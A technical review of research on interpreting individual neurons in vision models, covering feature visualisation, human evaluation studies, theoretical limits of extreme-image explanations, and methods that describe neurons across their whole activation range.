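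Feature visualisation is meant to separate them. It starts from random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the neuron's activation. It then shifts each pixel a little in that direction and repeats, often several hundred times. For a convolutional channel, the method usually increases the average of the activation map. Reversing the direction gives an image that activates the neuron as weakly as possible.

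The plain procedure produces noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints that favour more natural-looking structure. They often also reward differences within a set of images, so that the set can cover several things the neuron responds to. Advocates argue that the optimisation keeps only what raises the activation, so a picture with eyes and no face would settle the question about the dogs. Critics reply that the constraints also shape the picture and may produce some of what looks meaningful in it.

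Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that synthetic images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than photographs do. Synthetic images therefore show how the neuron behaves outside the range of activations that photographs produce.

### Choosing between two new images

Feature visualisation had been popular for years before anyone measured whether it helps people understand a neuron in a hidden layer. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that later studies adopted. It treats each channel of InceptionV1 as one unit. A participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit very weakly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it very strongly on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end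 of the unit's activation range. The participant chooses the one that activates the unit more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, then says how confident they are and learns the right answer.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural reference images and 82% with synthetic ones (±2 and ±4 percentage points, at two standard errors). Without references, they were close to chance. Correct answers also came 3.7 seconds faster with natural references. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included natural images only as a baseline. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 91% of trials with natural references but only 72% with synthetic ones. The advantage of natural images is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain.

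The second experiment also varied the reference images participants saw. With a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, accuracy fell to 73% for natural references and 64% for synthetic ones. Adding more references tended to help, as did including weakly activating ones. Three participants stressed that the weak images were important to their decisions. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did using units that Olah and colleagues had selected as especially interpretable.

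These scores show that images from the two ends of a typical unit's scale look different to people, and that a few examples are enough to learn the difference. They don't show that people can name what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and didn't know how the participants had done it. A participant may also succeed partly by elimination, recognising which photograph resembles the weak references.

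The scores reveal even less about moderate activations. A trial with natural references contains 20 photographs from a collection of 50,000, all from the two ends of the neuron's activation range. For the invented neuron with cars in the middle, the strong references would all be cats and the weak ones all background, so a participant could score 100% without seeing a car. A neuron that responds only to cats would get the same score, and so would the invented neuron on which cars and cats coincide, because its strong references would show some of each. The test therefore can't distinguish a monotonic feature from a non-monotonic one, or a monosemantic neuron from a polysemantic one.

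Borowski and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They list several criticisms of synthetic images, including that they may miss features that produce only, say, 70% of the maximum activation. They chose extreme photographs to estimate how well people could do under the best conditions, and warn that the result may not hold for less extreme photographs.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

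Someone who understands what activates a neuron should be able to predict how covering part of an image changes that activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. They tried every possible position for the square and, for each photograph, kept the two versions that activated the unit most and least. Participants had to decide which of the two activated it more. Five groups of 50 crowd workers did this with different references: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, or no references at all.

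The group without references was right 60% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67% with synthetic images (the abstract gives 68%) and to 66% or 67% with the other three kinds of reference. Synthetic images had no advantage over the other kinds, though they should have had one here if they isolate the cause of a unit's activation.

Even the gain over having no references is small. Always choosing the version in which the main object remains visible gives 63% accuracy without any information about the unit, and so does always choosing the version in which the square covers the area with less contrast. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers.

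The trials were part of the difficulty, since a square of fixed size can't precisely cover an irregular feature, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two versions differed more in activation. Still, the drop from 92% to 67% for natural references is large. In the earlier test, participants could compare the whole photograph with the references, whereas here both options show the same scene. Much of the earlier success may have come from recognising the kind of photograph that activates a unit, without knowing which part of it matters. The occluded images had lower activations than the originals, but they were all made from the most strongly activating photographs, so this test doesn't cover ordinary images with moderate activation either.

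### Larger and newer models

Networks larger than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, might have clearer neurons. To test this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first human test on nine models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million captioned images. For each model, at least 63 crowd workers judged 84 randomly chosen units, with 30 people judging each unit. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

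With natural references, participants were correct about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models scored better than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored somewhat worse, though most differences between models were not significant. Scores with natural references didn't depend on how accurately a model classified images. With synthetic references, the more accurate models had lower scores. Natural references again worked better than synthetic ones in every model where the researchers tested both.

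This fits reasonably well with the results of Dravid and colleagues, since a random sample mostly contains neurons that don't recur across models, and those neurons became more mixed as models grew. But the two studies measure different things. A polysemantic neuron can score well in the human test if its nine strong reference images happen to cover all its concepts, so equal scores across models don't mean the share of polysemantic neurons stayed the same.

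Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also made the test harder by choosing new photographs with less extreme activations. Participants did much worse, and the paper describes interpretability as breaking down "dramatically". This is the closest these human tests come to the middle of the activation scale, and it confirms that what people learn from the extreme images transfers badly to less extreme ones. It doesn't show that the neurons are non-monotonic, because photographs with closer activations should be harder to tell apart even if the neuron detects one concept at every level. Separating the two explanations requires looking at what the moderately activating images contain.

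Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released all the participants' answers so that others could develop automated measures. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced one called the Machine Interpretability Score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Human Involvement* (2024). A model of visual similarity replaces the participant and compares the new photographs with the references. The results correlate well with human scores, and the method is efficient enough that they applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. On average, models that classified images more accurately had less interpretable units. Like the human test, the score doesn't cover images that activate a neuron moderately, so a neuron can score very well whatever those images show.

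### What two extremes imply about the values in between

Geirhos and colleagues asked what anyone could learn from extreme images, while the human tests measure what people do with them. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that maps an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation rescaled to the same range. They assume that feature visualisation works perfectly, so it gives the images with the lowest and highest activations and the activations themselves, f_min and f_max. A "decoder" is any rule that uses these two images and their activations to predict f(x) for every other image. A person who studies the two images and then makes predictions also counts as a decoder.

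One decoder always guesses (f_min + f_max)/2, halfway between the extremes. Its error can never exceed half the distance between them, and it ignores what the two images look like. The main theorem shows that for many kinds of function, no other decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every function f of that kind, there is another function f′ of the same kind that has the same extremes as f and for which

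max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2,

where D(x) is the decoder's prediction for image x. A companion theorem covers an easier task, which is to say only whether f(x) is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

| What one knows about f in advance | Can one reliably predict f(x), at least approximately? | Can one reliably tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
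| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of flat or sloping straight pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
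| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Monotonic functions therefore fare no better than functions about which one knows nothing. The proof needs only two curves. Let x be a single number from 0 to 1, and take

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

Neither curve falls, and both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But f₁ stays at 0 until the halfway point and then rises, while f₂ rises to 1 by the halfway point and then stays there. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Averaged over the whole interval, the curves are 0.5 apart, so every decoder has an average error of at least 0.25 on one of them.

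Other assumptions help slightly more. A convex function can't rise above the straight line between its extremes, which might reduce the guaranteed error from half the difference between the maximum and minimum values to a quarter, but no further. A low limit on the slope helps because the function then has to climb nearly all the way from the minimum to the maximum, leaving it little room to vary. Even a weighted sum of two inputs can be ambiguous. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0), yet at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

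In this theorem, "monotonic" means that raising any pixel value never lowers the activation, or else never raises it. Hardly any useful detector would behave like that, since a cat detector should respond to both black cats and white ones. This report calls a neuron a monotonic feature if a concept becomes more common as the neuron's activation rises, which the theorem doesn't address.

The same kind of ambiguity affects that relation, though. A neuron's activation a can be rescaled so that it is 0 for the weakest image and 1 for the strongest. If none of the weakest images contain a wheel and half of the strongest do, the share with a wheel could rise steadily along the curve a/2, or rise and then fall along the curve a/2 + 2a(1 − a).

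| Activation a | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a wheel, monotonic curve | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Images with a wheel, hump-shaped curve | 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |

A researcher who looks only at the two ends gets 0% and 50% in either case. On the second curve, wheels are most common at an activation of about 0.63, where 78% of images contain one. If the researcher knew that the relation was monotonic, they could rule out this hump, because the share at every activation would have to be between 0% and 50%. They still couldn't work out the exact share, for the same reason that f₁ and f₂ differ at the halfway point. Extreme images are therefore considerably more informative about concepts when the relation is monotonic, but they can't establish that it is.

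Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorems are compatible with the human tests, in which people predicted activations far better than chance, because the theorems only rule out a guarantee that such predictions are correct. A person may be right about one unit, but another possible unit with the same extremes would prove them wrong, and there is no known way to tell in advance which unit they have. The human tests were also easier than either task in the theory, because their new photographs came from the two ends of the unit's activation range.

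It is unclear how often real networks contain such misleading units. The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that training on real images may make them common or rare. Collecting more of the strongest and weakest images doesn't remove the problem, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ very close to those peaks.

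The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units that already had human scores. They started feature visualisation from a strongly activating photograph and measured how sharply the direction of steepest increase turned from one step to the next. The less this direction turned, the higher the unit's human score tended to be (rank correlation −0.36). They call the evidence preliminary because the relationship was clear only for the first few steps and a second measure of straightness did not correlate significantly with the scores.

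### Visualisations that mislead

To show that misleading visualisations can occur in working networks, Geirhos and colleagues built some. They took the InceptionV1 output unit for feathers, F, and the one for donuts, D, and trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images that feature visualisation had produced. They then added three units:

B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F + kE − k), and A = B + C,

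where k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph that E classifies correctly, but feature visualisation produces a donut.

The same circuit can shuffle the visualisations of an entire layer or replace them with an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. Shuffling the whole output layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E is right 99.5% of the time.

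In a second method, which needs no classifier, Geirhos and colleagues added extra units to one layer of ResNet-50, each with a bias so negative that photographs never activate it. Synthetic images reach much higher activations and switch these units on, and the units then steer the optimisation. All 512 units in the layer produced nearly identical visualisations, but the network's accuracy did not change.

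These effects require someone to tamper with the network, which Geirhos and colleagues accept may rarely happen in practice. Their other experiment used an unmodified InceptionV1. If a synthetic "cat" image shows what makes the cat output respond to photographs, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For ten randomly chosen classes, they compared the activations layer by layer, rescaling the similarity so that 1 corresponds to two photographs of the same class and 0 to two photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity to the photographs rose only in the last third.

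A low score in the earliest layers may be harmless, since a synthetic image can have unusual colours and textures and still contain the right objects. A low score is more worrying in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The experiment covers only output units of one network and one way of making visualisations, but it plausibly explains why photographs did better in the human tests. Photographs with high activation would pass this check automatically. They can still mislead about the rest of the activation range, because the theorems apply to any method that shows only the extremes.

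### Extreme images as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful, and on their conference poster they describe it as "best used for exploration / hypothesis generation". They recommend combining it with photographs from the dataset and advise against using it to confirm an explanation. The human tests support this, since even nine synthetic images help people guess what activates a unit, and photographs help more.

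Studies of curve neurons and of AlexNet's Monarch unit used images at the extremes of a neuron's response range to suggest what it detects, then tested that idea with images from the rest of the range.

But this approach can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, and the strongest and weakest images don't reveal a concept confined to moderate activations. Researchers will find such a concept only if they also collect images from that range before deciding what to test.

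## What neurons respond to below their strongest activations

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduces an automatic way to name neurons and also examines images that activate them less strongly. The method uses CLIP to rate how well each word on a long list fits each image, then gives the neuron the word that best fits the 100 images that activate it most. For the neurons with the clearest names in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The names suited the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the wider samples showed quite different things that were only slightly related to the name. Names of colours continued to fit better than names of objects.

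They judged this by eye and give no scores. They also point out that the collection doesn't contain many images of any one object, which could explain what they saw. ImageNet's validation set, for instance, has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If a neuron responded more strongly to every goldfinch than to anything else, goldfinches would make up all of its top 0.1%, but only a tenth of its top 1% and a fiftieth of its top 5%. Most images in the wider samples would show something else, even though the name "goldfinch" was exactly right. A colour appears in far more photographs, so its examples run out later. The comparison therefore can't show whether a neuron also responds to a second concept or the collection has simply run out of images of the first.

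### Whether the weaker activations matter

Weaker activations need an explanation only if they affect what the network does. To measure this, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn. For every validation image x, they recorded the neuron's impact I(x), which averages the change in the network's accuracy and the change in its loss (a penalty for giving the right class a low probability). They then ranked the images by activation and calculated what share of the total impact came from the top fraction β:

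TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top β of images / Σ |I(x)| over all images.

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β.

| Images, most activating first | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

An image in the top 100 has about eight times the impact of an average image, but there are so few of them that they account for less than 2% of the neuron's total impact. A description based only on those 100 images therefore leaves the rest unexamined.

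These figures probably understate the importance of the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its usual output, which later layers have adapted to, so it disrupts the network even on images where the activation carries no particular information. Replacing the activation with its average would cause less disruption on those images and would probably give the top images a larger share of the effect.

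In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) examined the same question by dividing activations into five ranges and masking one range at a time. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and masking any of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. They conclude that the whole spectrum of activations affects the decision. But masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, about as much as masking a far larger number of weak ones, so a single strong activation matters much more than a single weak one.

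### A separate label for each range

The ranges come from a method for labelling neurons that extends work by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas. In 2020, they replaced Network Dissection's single concepts with logical formulas, which they built using a beam search like INVERT's. They kept Network Dissection's top 0.5% threshold and its overlap score (IoU), and judged 31% of neurons to be polysemantic because the neurons' formulas contained unrelated concepts.

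That percentage depends partly on how long the formulas are allowed to be. La Rosa and colleagues note that longer formulas can raise the IoU artificially. An extra "OR closet" is included if it improves the overlap even slightly, so its presence doesn't show that closets are an important part of what the neuron detects.

Clustered Compositional Explanations applies the same search to the whole range of positive activations:

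1. Record the neuron's activation maps for a set of images with labelled regions and enlarge them, as in Network Dissection.
2. Leave out the zeros and sort the remaining activations into five clusters of similar values, using the k-means algorithm. Since the activations are single numbers, each cluster is an interval, with the weakest in Cluster 1 and the strongest in Cluster 5.
3. For each interval, mark every pixel whose activation lies inside it, and search for the formula of three concepts that has the highest IoU with the marked area.
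4. Compare the five formulas.

Clustering is meant to keep activations with a shared meaning together, whereas fixed percentile cutoffs could split one concept between two ranges. When La Rosa and colleagues used ten or fifteen clusters, many labels repeated. They also had to speed up the search, which took more than an hour per neuron for a single range. Their version first calculates the highest IoU each formula could reach and skips those that can't score highest. This cut the number of formulas it had to score in full from about 39,700 to 129 on average, without changing which formula it selects.

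The experiments mainly covered the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The average IoU fell steadily from 0.27 in Cluster 1, which contains the weakest activations, to 0.09 in Cluster 5. The higher IoU in Cluster 1 does not necessarily mean that the weakest activations are the easiest to describe, because the labels there were mostly lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few labels recurred across neurons. The search produces labels of this kind when activations are random, and it gave them to all five clusters in untrained networks.

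The scores are high because the areas are large. If a range contains a third of all pixels and a label covers half of all pixels, their IoU is 0.25 even if they overlap only by chance. IoU scores from wide and narrow ranges are therefore not comparable.

La Rosa and colleagues call a range "unspecialised" if it receives one of these default labels. Cluster 1 was unspecialised for 93% of neurons, Cluster 2 for 37%, and the three higher clusters for almost none. In a DenseNet-161 layer without a ReLU, negative values fill the lowest clusters and values near zero fall in the middle one, which was unspecialised for 95% of neurons. The absence of a recognisable concept therefore goes with activations close to zero rather than with the lowest activations.

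Above the unspecialised activation ranges, some neurons became more specific as activation rose. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts. Other neurons responded to different concepts in different ranges, such as neuron 368, whose labels include windmill, closet and amusement park.

### From 31% to 85%

La Rosa and colleagues inspected the labels of 128 randomly chosen neurons and counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels in all its activation ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this standard, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the highest range. La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective and that the percentages are only an indication.

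Some of the increase comes from the stricter test, which requires up to fifteen concepts per neuron to all be related, up from at most a few. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing an unrelated mixture, 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of neurons would have at least one such range, even before comparing concepts across ranges. The ranges of one neuron surely aren't independent, so the close match with 85% is partly luck, but the calculation shows how quickly the failure rate can rise as more ranges are tested. The default colour labels can't have counted against a neuron automatically. If they had, no more than about 7% of neurons could have passed, because 93% were unspecialised in Cluster 1, but about 15% did.

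The way the method marks pixels may add further spurious concepts. Enlarging a channel's coarse map creates intermediate values between high and low ones, so a strong response to a windmill would have a rim of moderate activation over the surrounding sky or grass. La Rosa and colleagues observed that lower activations often capture what surrounds the object detected by the higher ones. They interpret this as part of the neuron's specialisation, but the rim would produce the same pattern in a neuron that responds only to windmills. The rim is a less plausible explanation for lower activations on closets, which are rarely near windmills.

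The 85% is thus better evidence that labels change along the activation scale than that most neurons detect several unrelated things.

### Predicting the activation with a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng object that fifteen concepts joined by logical operators are hard to understand. They describe the whole range with one short formula instead, in which each concept has a weight:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + … + wₘP(cₘ|x).

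Here P(cᵢ|x) is the probability that image x contains concept cᵢ, and s(x) is the predicted activation. An explanation might be "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The probabilities come either from the dataset's class labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that can recognise several concepts in one image. With SigLIP, the candidate concepts are the class names, Network Dissection's labels and a list of 6,800 English nouns.

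The weights minimise the squared difference between s(x) and the real activation over 70% of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. That still leaves too many concepts, so a second step starts with an empty explanation and adds concepts one at a time. Each time, it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts or when the improvement becomes too small. For ResNet-50, the explanations average between four and five concepts.

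They test an explanation by simulation. A different SigLIP model estimates how likely each concept is to be present in images not used in the fitting, and the formula turns these estimates into predicted activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations across all these images (10,000 for ImageNet). They treat explanations from older methods as formulas with a single concept.

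| Network (training data) | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Linear, class labels | Linear, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-100) | – | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 (ImageNet) | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Linear explanations are about twice as good as the best older method on ResNet-50, but their correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations in ResNet-50 with the simulated ones and measured how much the network's loss changed on each image. On a scale where 1 means no change and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average, linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. They believe a large part of the problem is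 that some neurons have no simple explanation, though poor explanations and a poor simulator are also possible reasons for the low scores.

More concepts do help, though. When Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, limited the SigLIP version to one concept per neuron, its score on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.24. They also simulated Clustered Compositional Explanations, which scored 0.15 with fifteen concepts, barely above the 0.14 of Mu and Andreas's original method. The comparison is not quite fair, because linear explanations are fitted to predict activations, which is what simulation scores, whereas the logical formulas are fitted to overlap with regions. The formulas' concept list also lacks the animal species that neurons in ImageNet networks often respond to.

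### One direction for each concept

A linear explanation may contain several concepts, but it is monotonic in each of them. If the other probabilities stay the same, raising the probability of "dog" always moves the predicted activation in the same direction, which depends on the sign of the weight. The formula can't describe a neuron for which dogs raise the activation in snow and lower it indoors, unless "dog in snow" is a separate concept.

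This runs from image to activation, and it doesn't make the neuron a monotonic feature for every concept in the formula. The invented neuron from the first section, with averages of 0 for background, 2 for cars and 4 for cats, has the linear explanation

s(x) = 2P(car|x) + 4P(cat|x).

A car always raises the prediction, but a cat raises it more, so cars are most common in the middle of the scale. With perfect labels, this formula has a correlation of 0.96 with the activations, compared with 0.83 for either "cat" alone or "cat OR car". The linear explanation can therefore reveal a response to cars that a one-concept description would miss. It also differs from the explanation of the other invented neuron, which responds equally to cars and cats and whose explanation gives each a weight of 4.

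Different weights don't prove that the two concepts occupy different ranges. A weight reflects an average, so "car" would also get a weight of 2 if half the cars had an activation of 4 and the other half had an activation of 0. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the images at each activation level. Oikarinen and Weng do this for some neurons by dividing the range from zero to the maximum activation into eight equal intervals and plotting the classes of the images in each one. Neuron 140 in the last stage of ResNet-50 responds to birds across nearly the whole range, although the kinds of bird change. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones.

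### Weaker evidence or a different concept

Birds of a different kind and dogs below snow could both be labeled "other concepts", but the responses to them may have very different causes. A neuron that detects one thing will respond weakly to images that only partly resemble it. The study of curve neurons in InceptionV1 describes these weak responses in the most detail.

Neuron 3b:379 fires for only 11% of the dataset. In random samples from each activation level, the images with the highest activations show clear curves. At lower positive activations, the curves are too flat, slightly tilted or broken by an angle. Where the activation before the ReLU is near zero, most images contain straight lines or no arc. The labels that fit the images therefore change with activation level, much as they do in Clustered Compositional Explanations, but here the images depart gradually from a single shape.

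Many weakly activating images seemed to contain no curve, so the researchers checked what had caused the response. Each neuron in the previous layer contributes exactly its activation times the connecting weight to the value before the ReLU. The researchers turned these contributions back into pictures and found faint curves in many of the images that the human labeller had classed as unrelated. The same technique can show which part of an object a neuron responds to. Clocks are common among the images that most strongly activate the neuron 3b:379, so without this check one might mistake it for a clock detector.

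They also drew artificial shapes. An angle activated the neuron weakly when one of its sides lay along the preferred curve, and more strongly as its corner was rounded into an arc. A straight edge at the right orientation also gave a partial response, as expected if the neuron responds to it as a curve with a very large radius. So edges and angles activate the neuron to the extent that they resemble a curve, not as separate concepts that share the neuron with curves.

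The evidence for purity is incomplete. The researchers found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, and conclude that any secondary function must be rare. They hand-labelled images for only one neuron, in an early layer where the concept is a simple shape. Such concepts vary by degrees, are easy to draw and occur in many photographs, which may also be why colours held up better than objects in the appendix to *CLIP-Dissect*.

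Their methods would nevertheless help with later neurons. The plot for neuron 136 relies on ImageNet's class labels, which record that a photograph shows a husky but not that the husky is standing in snow. If the dogs at lower activations are mostly outdoors in winter, the neuron may be responding to a small amount of snow rather than to dogs. If dogs on a sofa activate it just as much, it does respond to dogs. The contributions from the previous layer could also help distinguish these cases. If snow and dogs activate the neuron through the same earlier neurons, they probably share a feature, whereas different earlier neurons would suggest two concepts.

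### Scoring a description on every image

Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowd workers which images contain the concept in a neuron's description, then calculated the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations over the whole dataset. Having three workers label each of the 50,000 validation images would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample is cheaper, but it may not include the concept at all. A random sample of 90 images has less than a one in ten chance of including a given ImageNet class.

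Their solution is importance sampling. It picks images that are likely to affect the result more often, then gives them less weight in the calculation to compensate. The chance of picking image x is roughly proportional to

|ā(x) × c̄(x)|,

where ā(x) is the activation minus its average, divided by its standard deviation, and c̄(x) is SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, rescaled in the same way. This reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

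Workers also gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. At that rate, a single worker looking for the 50 goldfinches in the validation set would recognise about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500 other photographs. To correct for this, Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine two workers' answers with a prior probability that the concept is present. When the prior came from SigLIP, they needed about a fifth as many ratings as with simpler ways of combining answers. This lowered the cost to $0.72 per description, so they could compare five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks for $720.

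| Method (one description per neuron) | ResNet-50, same prior for all images | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, same prior for all images | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, one concept | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
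| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use large language models to write detailed descriptions, but they did no better overall than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these descriptions fit too closely to the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and that their quality varies more from neuron to neuron. They say linear explanations performed best because no other method was fitted to the entire range of activations.

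That explanation is plausible, but linear explanations have a clearer lead when the prior comes from SigLIP, which also produced them. With the same prior for all images, linear explanations scored 0.178 on ResNet-50 and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.158, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013, so the gap could easily be chance. The crowd study also tested only single descriptions, so it doesn't show whether people would confirm the several concepts in a full linear explanation.

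The correlation uses every image but gives more weight to those whose activations are further from the neuron's average. An image with an average activation has ā(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the correlation, whatever it shows. The invented neuron's activations for cars are exactly average, so "car" alone scores zero. Most real neurons are inactive for most images, so their average is near the bottom of the scale and moderate activations count, though less than strong ones.

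### The case for describing only the top

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, disagree with the move to wider ranges, arguing that low activations may lead to ambiguous interpretations. They return to the 20 images that activate a neuron most strongly and try to describe them more reliably. They first exclude neurons without a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times the median. They then crop the most activating part of each image, group the crops, and use CLIP to propose concepts for each group. Finally, they use an image generator to make pictures of each concept and calculate its activation rate, which is the share of pictures that activate the neuron above its top 1% threshold.

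On ResNet-50, their concepts had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this difference comes from a verification step that discards concepts with a below-average rate and recalculates the average from the rest. Without that step, the average was 73%.

Unlike the other methods in this section, the generated pictures test whether a concept activates the neuron outside the photographs that suggested it. But the threshold limits which concepts can pass. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds, so its validation set contains about 5,900 photographs of dogs, while the top 1% of the set is 500 images. Even if a neuron responded more strongly to every dog than to anything else, fewer than 9% of the dogs would be above the threshold. If generated dogs activated it as real ones do, "dog" would fail the test for this perfect dog detector, as well as for a neuron like 136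 that may respond to dogs only at moderate activation.

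## Whether different concepts occupy different activation ranges

ResNet-50's neuron 136 activates strongly for snow and less strongly for dogs. A neuron might therefore respond to several concepts and still separate them, if each concept had its own activation range. Analyses that use top-1% thresholds rule out this possibility in advance. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue most directly for separate ranges, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, but they studied language models.

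### Text categories in four language models

The experiments used BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all fine-tuned to classify texts, and Llama-3.2-3B, which was not fine-tuned and was only given a few examples in its prompt. The concepts were the labels of five datasets, which cover positive or negative sentiment (IMDB and SST2), six emotions, four kinds of news (AG-News) and 14 kinds of encyclopedia article (DBPedia-14). A neuron here is one coordinate of the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. Its activation can be negative because no ReLU sets negative values to zero.

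Haider and colleagues ranked neurons by their average absolute activation for each category, and called a neuron polysemantic if it was in the top 30% for more than one category. On IMDB, more than 60% of GPT-2's top neurons were the same for positive and negative reviews. This criterion is weak because a neuron with large activations for every text meets it, even if it doesn't respond to any particular concept.

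For each category, a neuron's activations formed a roughly normal curve. Across Llama's neurons, the average skewness was close to 0 and the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal curve. Depending on the dataset, between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons had a cumulative distribution within 10 percentage points of the normal one. It is therefore reasonable to describe each concept by a single interval of activations. But a random half of the texts would probably give a near-normal curve too, so the shape alone doesn't show that a neuron distinguishes between concepts.

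Whether different concepts occupy different activation ranges depends on how much their curves overlap. The abstract describes the overlap as "minimal", but the appendix, which uses AUROC to measure the overlap between pairs of categories, reports more mixed results.

| Model and dataset | Comparisons with less than 25% overlap | Comparisons with more than 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | 86% | 4% |
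| BERT, Emotions | 56% | 12% |
| BERT, AG-News | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 23% | 24% |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama, Emotions | 4% | 42% |
| Llama, AG-News | 18% | 28% |

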